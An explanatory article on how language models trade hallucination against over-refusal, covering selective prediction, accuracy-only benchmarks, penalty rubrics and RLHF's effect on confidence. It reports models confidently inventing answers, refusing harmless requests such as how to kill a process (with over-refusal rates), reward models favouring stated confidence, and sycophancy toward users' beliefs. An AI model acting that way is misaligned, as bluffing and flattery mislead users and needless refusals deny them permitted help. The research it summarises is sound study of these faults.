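# Why fixing hallucination alone or answering alone tends to cause the opposite fault in language models

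## False answers, needless refusals and the threshold between them

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each from those its training has made likely. People use these models to look up facts, write code and get advice, but two opposite faults limit how far they can rely on the answers. One is hallucination, in which the model presents a plausible falsehood as fact. Researchers also call this confabulation when it happens because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The other fault is over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request or a question it could have answered correctly. Declining to answer, rightly or wrongly, is called abstention.

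Many methods of reducing false answers or needless refusals are single-objective fixes, meaning changes in training or scoring that count only one of the two faults. A fix that reduces false answers often makes the model refuse questions it could answer, and one that reduces refusals often makes it invent more answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know.

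The standard example of over-refusal comes from programming, where to "kill" a process means to stop a running program. In 2023, several models refused to explain how to do this, apparently because of the word "kill". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on that training method, describes the question as a common test at the time. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reproduces one such refusal, in which the model adds that it is "important to handle processes and their termination in a safe and responsible manner".

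Refusals as crude as this have become rarer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused 0.4 to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of safe prompts that look dangerous, but 15.2 to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than from the model's own training. On OR-Bench-Hard, another hard set, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%.

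There are also several reasons to abstain. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), sorts them by the query, which may be ambiguous or ask for something no one could know; by the model's knowledge; and by human values, as when someone asks for help in doing harm. The trade-off is easiest to explain for factual questions that have an answer, which the model may or may not know.

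Three stages of training shape how the model responds to such a question. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### Counting the outcomes

A factual question can end in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. Two ratios summarise a whole test:

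coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

False answers and needless refusals both belong to selective prediction, the study of predictors that can decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the field to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow and credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with its modern form as a trade-off between risk and coverage.

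Over-refusal is harder to count than error, because an abstention leaves nothing to grade. One common measure, which Wen and colleagues list as the over-conservativeness score, is a model's abstention rate on the questions it should answer. The score depends on how researchers choose those questions. If they include every question that has an answer, the score also penalizes the model for abstaining where it would have been wrong. A cleaner method is to ask the question again, instruct the model never to abstain, and grade its answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, did this with twelve versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). When forced to answer, they were right on 35 to 61% of the questions.

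Deciding when to abstain requires an estimate of the chance of being right, and two separate qualities of that estimate matter: calibration and distinguishing ability. An estimate is calibrated when confidence matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues note that pretraining tends to produce calibration, because fitting a model to text by maximum likelihood pushes its probabilities towards the true frequencies. Distinguishing ability is how well the estimate separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

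A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it gets 54% of a test right and assigns 54% confidence to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but the scores are no help in choosing which questions to skip, because they are all the same.

### Where answering starts to pay

Let a correct answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost λ points, the error penalty. A model with probability q of being right can expect to earn, if it answers,

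q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

points. This is better than the 0 for abstaining exactly when

q > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. It is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.75 for λ = 3 and 0.9 for λ = 9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and even a wild guess is worth making, which is why scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow worked on automatic character recognition, where a machine could "reject" a doubtful pattern and leave it to a rescan or a human inspector. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, restates a rule that Chow had first derived in 1957: reject whenever the probability of the likeliest reading falls below 1 − t, where

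t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

and the three W's are the costs of a reject, a correct reading and an error. Put in costs of 0, −1 and λ, and t comes to 1/(1 + λ), so the cutoff 1 − t is λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as above. Chow also described the side effect that matters here. Rejection turns would-be errors into rejects, but it does the same to some would-be correct readings, and the exchange is "seldom one for one".

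A developer may not want to assign a numerical penalty to errors. Two alternatives are to fix a maximum risk and answer as many questions as possible within it, or to fix a minimum coverage and keep the risk as low as possible. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which gives the best available answer when its expected loss is below a cutoff and abstains when it is above. Only the position of the cutoff depends on the formulation. When the expected loss is exactly at the cutoff, the strategy may have to choose randomly whether to answer.

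The mathematics does not determine how large λ should be. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer best, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Every positive λ fits that ranking, so two developers could both follow it and end up with very different models. The right value also depends on the situation, because a made-up load limit for an elevator does more damage than a made-up expansion of an acronym.

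The rule also assumes that the estimate of q is right. If λ = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so a model that is 90% confident on a batch of questions will answer them. Its confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per question, but if its accuracy is only 60%, it loses an average of 0.6 instead. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, notes more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the probabilities contain errors.

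### A hundred questions

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It has probability 0.9 of being right on 40 of them, 0.5 on another 30 and 0.1 on the last 30, and its confidence matches these probabilities. The table gives the average result of four policies.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Risk | Points at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% | 46% | −84 |
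| Answer the best 70 | 51 | 19 | 3 | 70% | 27% | −6 |
| Answer the best 40 | 36 | 4 | 18 | 40% | 10% | 24 |
| Answer the best 40, and those of the middle 30 that the model knows | 51 | 4 | 3 | 55% | 7% | 39 |

Only the threshold changes between the top row and the third. Wrong answers fall from 46 to 4, but the model also gives up 18 answers that would have been right. This trade-off worsens as the model refuses more questions. Refusing the worst 30 removes 27 wrong answers and 3 right ones, while refusing the middle 30 removes 15 of each. Refusing the best 40 as well would remove the last 4 wrong answers, along with 36 right ones. Chow proved that this pattern holds in general for the optimum rule. Rejection reduces errors most at the start, and each further cut in the error rate requires more rejections than the last.

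The best threshold depends on λ. At λ = 3, the best of the three thresholds is the one at which the model answers 40 questions. At λ = 1, the middle group breaks even, so answering 70 questions earns the same 32 points as answering 40. At λ = 9, even the best 40 questions earn a net score of zero (36 points won and 36 lost), the same as refusing the entire test.

The bottom row needs a different kind of change. Suppose the model can answer 15 of the middle 30 questions correctly, and the 0.5 only reflects that it cannot tell which 15. If it could, it would answer those and skip the rest, for a total of 51 right and 4 wrong. That is 15 more right answers than it gets by answering 40 questions, with the same number of errors, and 15 fewer errors than it gets by answering 70, with the same number of right answers. Better distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it cannot therefore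 reduces both faults, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

In this example, the sorting raises the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. Better calibration plays no part in the gain, because the model's confidence matches its accuracy both before and after.

A model can also improve by knowing more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show that risk at a fixed coverage can fall in only two ways. The model can produce fewer wrong answers in the first place, which they call answering ability, or it can withhold wrong answers instead of right ones, which they call distinguishing ability. Coverage has to be fixed because a model could otherwise lower its risk just by raising the threshold.

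### Why one number misleads

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. A cautious one answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bold one answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The bold model has higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly (72% versus 4.95%), but also a higher hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered incorrectly (8% versus 0.05%).

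The rankings differ because each score treats abstentions differently. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate counts it the same as a correct one, and accuracy minus the hallucination rate puts it halfway between. On the penalty scale, the bold model ranks higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 8.4 points, and the cautious model ranks higher above that. Someone who reports only accuracy or only the hallucination rate is therefore making an assumption about λ, perhaps without noticing.

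Neither score measures how well a model chooses what to answer. The bold model might also be 99% right if it gave only the 5% of its answers it was most confident in. A model can also improve its hallucination rate without any skill at choosing. If it withheld half of its answers to the 100 questions at random, the rate would drop from 46% to 23%, while the risk stayed at 46%. A fair comparison holds coverage equal. If both models gave 40 answers, the one that can sort the middle group would give the 15 it is sure of and 25 from the best group, and would get 2.5 wrong on average, compared with 4 for the other model.

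A model that abstains more often is not necessarily applying a threshold. Moon argues that a model can follow a threshold stated in the prompt only if abstention is an available reply, it has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it compares that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested these requirements separately in the twelve small models. With the threshold at 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

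Poor self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Larger models seem to respond more. Moon notes that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tried abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had never answered. For small models at least, changing the stakes hardly affects the abstention rate, even though rewording the prompt can change it enormously.

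### Objective, data or limit

When fixing one fault causes the other, the cause may be the objective. A model scored only on its wrong answers does best by refusing all of the 100 questions, while a model scored only on its right answers does best by answering them all. This is true no matter how much the model knows or how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so the remedy is to change what the score counts.

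The training data can cause the same problem even when the objective is balanced. If the example answer is "I don't know" for questions this particular model could have answered, training on those examples teaches it to withhold what it knows. Replacing the examples might fix this, but changing λ would not.

The remaining possibility is that the model may be unable to tell the 15 middle questions it knows from the 15 it does not, in which case it will lose, on average, one right answer for every error it avoids among them. It would take a formal proof to settle whether some trade-off is unavoidable in principle, but a limit can also be specific to one model and be overcome with a better signal of confidence. For each documented case of a fix that backfired, the question is which of these causes was at work and how much of the damage each explains.

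## Scoring models on accuracy alone rewards guessing

In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives these figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. Per hundred questions, o4-mini answered 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26λ per hundred questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ, so o4-mini stays ahead only if λ is below 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who minds a wrong answer even a twentieth as much as they value a right one should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

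### Why a guess beats an abstention

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Because errors carry no penalty, the answering threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer. They assume a finite list of plausible replies, at least one of which will earn the point. The replies' probabilities of earning it therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has an expected score above the zero that abstaining earns.

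The expected gain from guessing can be tiny. OpenAI gives the example of asking a model for a birthday it has no information about, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guessed would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong. Its accuracy would be 0.27 percentage points higher than that of a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same point with two imaginary models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint released with OpenAI's post. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is similar but always guesses when unsure, so it scores higher when only accuracy counts.

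The proof assumes that some reply other than an abstention is correct, but test designers can write questions for which abstaining is the correct answer. In BBQ, a test for social bias, many questions give too little information to answer, and the answer marked correct is that one cannot know. Such questions reward abstention even under right-or-wrong grading. They don't help with the ordinary case, in which an answer exists but the model may not know it.

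Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive affects real models through developers, who choose training data, methods and model designs partly by benchmark scores. Models therefore tend to acquire whatever behaviour the scores reward. This is plausible, but they do not measure how strong the effect is, and OpenAI grants that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower than its predecessor on this test, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure if it accepts a lower ranking.

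### How popular benchmarks grade

To see how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 and picked out ten evaluations. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the mathematics sets MATH and Omni-MATH, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. The nine also include SWE-bench, in which models repair real software and a faulty repair scores the same as an admission of uncertainty.

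The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Even there, a guess may score higher than an abstention. Under the grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and "I don't know" fits that description. A reply that is fair but has some issues gets 5 or 6, and the instructions list hallucinations as one such issue.

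Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, would have a calibration error of zero.

The survey is now more than a year old, and a newer composite ranking, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives some weight to avoiding false answers. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations, and 5% of the total depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. Most of the other 95% rewards right answers and completed tasks. One component, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has the model state its confidence in each answer, but the score depends only on whether the answer is right.

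### A fix that costs accuracy

If accuracy rewards guessing, a method that reduces false answers should look like a step backwards. Kalai and colleagues tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four frontier models. Their fix had three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the user gets the first answer. If not, the model abstains.

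The idea is that a model that knows a fact will repeat it, while one that is making up an answer will often give a different one the next time. The table gives the results before and after the fix. The shares of wrong answers are calculated by subtraction, using the other two columns.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
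| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The fix lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. With an error penalty (λ) of 1, however, all four scores rose. GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for each right one it gave up, and Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two. On these figures, the fix improves every model's score once λ exceeds roughly 0.53.

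The scoring rule explains why the fix looks bad, but right answers are lost because agreement between two samples is an imperfect sign of knowledge. A model can be right once and wrong the next time, or make the same mistake twice. Changing the score would credit the fix for the errors it avoids, but the right answers would still be lost. Keeping them would require a better signal of what the model knows.

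### Writing the penalty into the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. A model given the penalty can guess when there is no penalty for being wrong and abstain when the penalty is high. Under an ordinary closed rubric, it has to infer how much an error matters.

In the experiment, they described the stakes as partial credit for abstaining. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts these to the usual scale, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The credit t is therefore the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, and a credit of 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

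Kalai and colleagues reran the two small models from the start of this section with and without a rubric. Without one, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When the question stated that only right answers earned credit and that the model should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The older model, o4-mini, had scored higher at first because it guessed more readily, which hid that GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more questions.

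The rerun also indicates that GPT-5-mini's abstentions had mostly prevented wrong answers. When its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without the rubric.

Among the four frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 changed most when told to guess, going from 37% right to 46%. The others gained at most one percentage point because they were already answering nearly every question. Stating in the question that a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1 also raised scores, without any other fix. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

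With open rubrics, the two-sample fix improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so at zero Kalai and colleagues used a different prompt, which had the model choose the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points. It shows that a method can adapt to a stated penalty, but the original fix, which abstains when the two answers disagree, would still have lowered accuracy.

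Without the fix, however, stating the right objective was not enough to produce the right behaviour. The models still had the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 mentioned earlier. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the question included an instruction to answer only when more than 75% sure. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. The models could also have had usable estimates of their chances but not applied the threshold to them, as Moon found in much smaller models.

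Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that closed rubrics better reflect real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model might learn to abstain well when a question states the penalty but keep guessing when it does not. Their three-way grading leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which may often be the most useful reply.

### Announcing the payoffs in a prompt

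Users may not state a threshold, but a company that builds a product on a model can put one in the model's standing instructions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested how far such instructions can go without any retraining. Their prompt asks the model for a confidence score with its answer and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. It also announces payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Answering then pays when

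q − (1 − q) > 0.4,

which gives a threshold of 0.7, equivalent to an error penalty of about 2.3.

Zong and colleagues, like Moon, collected forced guesses, which show how many of the withheld answers would have been right. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that emphasizes little-known facts.

| Prompt | Coverage | Risk | Right answers kept | Wrong answers withheld |
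|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 99% | 5% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 47% | 88% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 81% | 64% |

The plain instruction to admit uncertainty discourages wrong answers but not unnecessary abstention. Under it, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the right answers it could have given, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM penalizes both faults, and with it GPT-5 mini kept most of its right answers while withholding nearly two thirds of its errors.

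Zong and colleagues measured how well a model chose when to abstain by taking the share of wrong answers it withheld and subtracting the share of right answers it withheld. Averaged over three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on this measure than the best competing method at the same coverage. For GPT-5 mini, though, keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better. When the researchers removed or varied parts of the prompt, the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect, while asking for confidence kept the models from abstaining indiscriminately.

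I-CALM does less well when scored by the announced payoffs. GPT-5 mini would have earned about 0.34 points per question under I-CALM and about 0.45 under the plain instruction, compared with 0.40 for abstaining every time. Zong and colleagues' measure ranks the two prompts in the opposite order because it gives equal weight to the share of right answers kept and the share of errors caught, regardless of the penalty for an error. Even when told the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered more often than they justified, much as the frontier models did at penalties of 3 and 9.

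### Frontier models on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to an error penalty of 1. Version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

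The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, with a definition that is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. It differs from risk and from the share of all questions answered wrongly. A model can combine high accuracy with a very high hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the original version of the benchmark. It therefore answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly and rarely abstained. Its net score of 13 was still the highest at the time.

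Under this definition, a model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30, for a hallucination rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it skipped, it still gives 30 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 60% because those errors are now 30 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, rather than 30 of 60.

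In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* after the October launch, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46.

Based on these figures, Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and leaves the rest unanswered or only partly answered. Fable 5.1 gets about 68% right and 22% wrong, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. Ranking them by accuracy alone would hide that Fable 5.1 gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

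Two successive Claude models show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. On the original version, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 65.4% for Fable 5 and 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points. Fable 5.1 therefore ranks higher on accuracy, even though the net score did not change.

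Google's models have changed in the opposite direction. Carbon's accuracy is at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's was, on a set with the easiest questions removed, and its hallucination rate is 11%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. Refusing to answer difficult questions could not have produced both results by itself, because it would have lowered accuracy. Carbon must also be able to answer more questions correctly, or be better at identifying which ones it can answer.

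But a model can also get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer nearly everything. In late standings for the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%. Its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 43, so it must have failed to give a full answer to more than half of the questions. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate needs similar care. Its net score is not among the top three on version 1.1, and with so few errors this is possible only if it gets fewer than half of the questions right.

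The Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. For a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 32, one more right answer in place of an abstention raises the index by about 0.07 points, while one more wrong answer lowers it by about 0.13. Guessing therefore raises this model's index on average only if the chance of being right exceeds about 63%. On Fable 5.1's rounded figures, answering more questions would not raise the index even if the answers were right. Each right answer in place of an abstention would lower it very slightly, because the increase in the hallucination rate would subtract more than the gain in accuracy would add.

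## Preference training can make answers sound more certain than they are

Benchmark scores affect a model indirectly, through its developers' choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects it more directly, by turning people's opinions of the model's replies into a score and training the model to raise that score. But people often cannot check whether a reply is true, so the score may depend partly on how sure the reply sounds.

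### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. It has three steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Raters repeat this for many thousands of prompts.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, the reward.
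3. The original model writes new replies and the reward model scores them. Developers use these scores for reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization).

If two replies A and B have rewards R_A and R_B, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).

If two answers have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and a gap of 0.2 raises the chance of choosing the higher-reward answer to 55%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

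A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the raters compared. If the third step maximized reward alone, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence,

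where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For any two replies,

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((R_A − R_B)/β).

This formula shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to state a claim flatly or with a hedge, and raters prefer the flat version 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the odds of the flat version rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the trained model states the claim flatly 88% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, but it pushes the model in the same direction. The KL penalty limits this change, but it does not depend on whether the claim is true.

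How much preference training rewards a guess depends on how many errors the raters notice. Suppose a rater prefers a confident answer to "I'm not sure" unless they notice that the answer is wrong. If the answer has probability q of being right and the rater notices a fraction d of errors, the confident answer wins with probability 1 − d(1 − q). When the rater notices every error, the confident answer wins more than half the time only if q is above 0.5, the same threshold as with an error penalty of 1. If the rater notices 60% of errors, the threshold falls to about 0.17. If the rater notices fewer than 50%, the confident answer wins most comparisons even if it is always wrong.

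### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that this kind of training harms calibration. Two plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave each option on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with how often that option was right. Before post-training, which included RLHF, the probabilities matched the actual frequencies almost perfectly, and the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074.

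RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam collection, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Individual results moved in both directions. For example, its LSAT score rose from 67% to 72%, while its SAT writing score fell from 90.9% to 84.1%.

The plots compare the model at the start and end of post-training, so they do not isolate the effect of RLHF. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured the stages separately in other models. Training on example instructions and answers damaged calibration significantly, and longer training did more damage. Three rounds of RLHF after that caused no significant additional damage. Some of GPT-4's loss of calibration may therefore have come from training on example answers, before RLHF.

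The damage may also be fairly easy to repair. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but a simple temperature adjustment largely fixed this on several tests. The adjustment divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities by a constant, here 2.5, and converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. With two options, a probability of 98% becomes 83%. The ranking of the options doesn't change, so the model still picks the same answer. RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence, but that confidence still helped indicate which answers were likely to be right. The paper warns, however, that more intensive training might do damage that this adjustment cannot repair.

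### Reward models that favour high confidence

Users normally see a model's words, not its probabilities, so Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied the confidence that models state on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared two small open models before and after preference training. One was trained with PPO and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the models' confidence scores varied widely before preference training and were mostly high afterward.

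To find out why, Leng and colleagues added random confidence scores to pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models. The reward models consistently rated the same reply higher with a confidence score of 7 to 10 than with a score of 0 to 3, even when the reply was bad. They also rated the worse reply in a pair above the better one much more often when the worse reply had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score.

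They then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. The table gives its results on CommonsenseQA when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. The average confidence is calculated as the accuracy plus the calibration error, which gives the exact average if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
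| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% | 0.58 |
| RLHF with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% | 0.56 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but for Llama 3 8B the calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons (six question sets, each prompted in two ways). Average confidence, calculated as in the table, rose in all twelve, but by no more than 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy usually rose by more, narrowing the gap between them. Calibration error can therefore fall even when a model has become more confident.

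The effect was much stronger when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model scored stated confidence directly. The model then got only 10.5% of its direct answers right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its calibration error was 0.895 and its AUROC was 0.5, as would be expected if it claimed 10 out of 10 confidence every time.

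Correcting the reward model reduced the problem, which is good evidence that its bias was a cause. Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The calibration error on CommonsenseQA fell to 0.121, but the AUROC remained slightly below its level before RLHF. The language model had become less confident on average, but its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

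It is less clear how far this applies to current frontier models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that instruction tuning and RLHF still harm calibration, but the evidence it cites is the GPT-4 report. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this directly on a newer small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for sycophancy, or agreeing with the user against the evidence. Despite the paper's title, the calibration error rose by only 0.006, and the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The training made only two passes through the data, so a longer run might have a larger effect.

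The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested were overconfident, but the results do not show which stage of training caused this. To find out, researchers would need to test the same model before and after each stage, and developers of the leading closed models do not usually release the earlier versions.

### Agreement as another way to please a rater

Sycophancy can arise in the same way as overconfidence. A rater who holds a false belief and cannot check it may find a reply that agrees with them more convincing than one that corrects them. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly.

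Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took pairs of replies from a data set that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants, described each pair by 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the rater chose. The model predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of the test pairs, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. All else equal, raters favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs.

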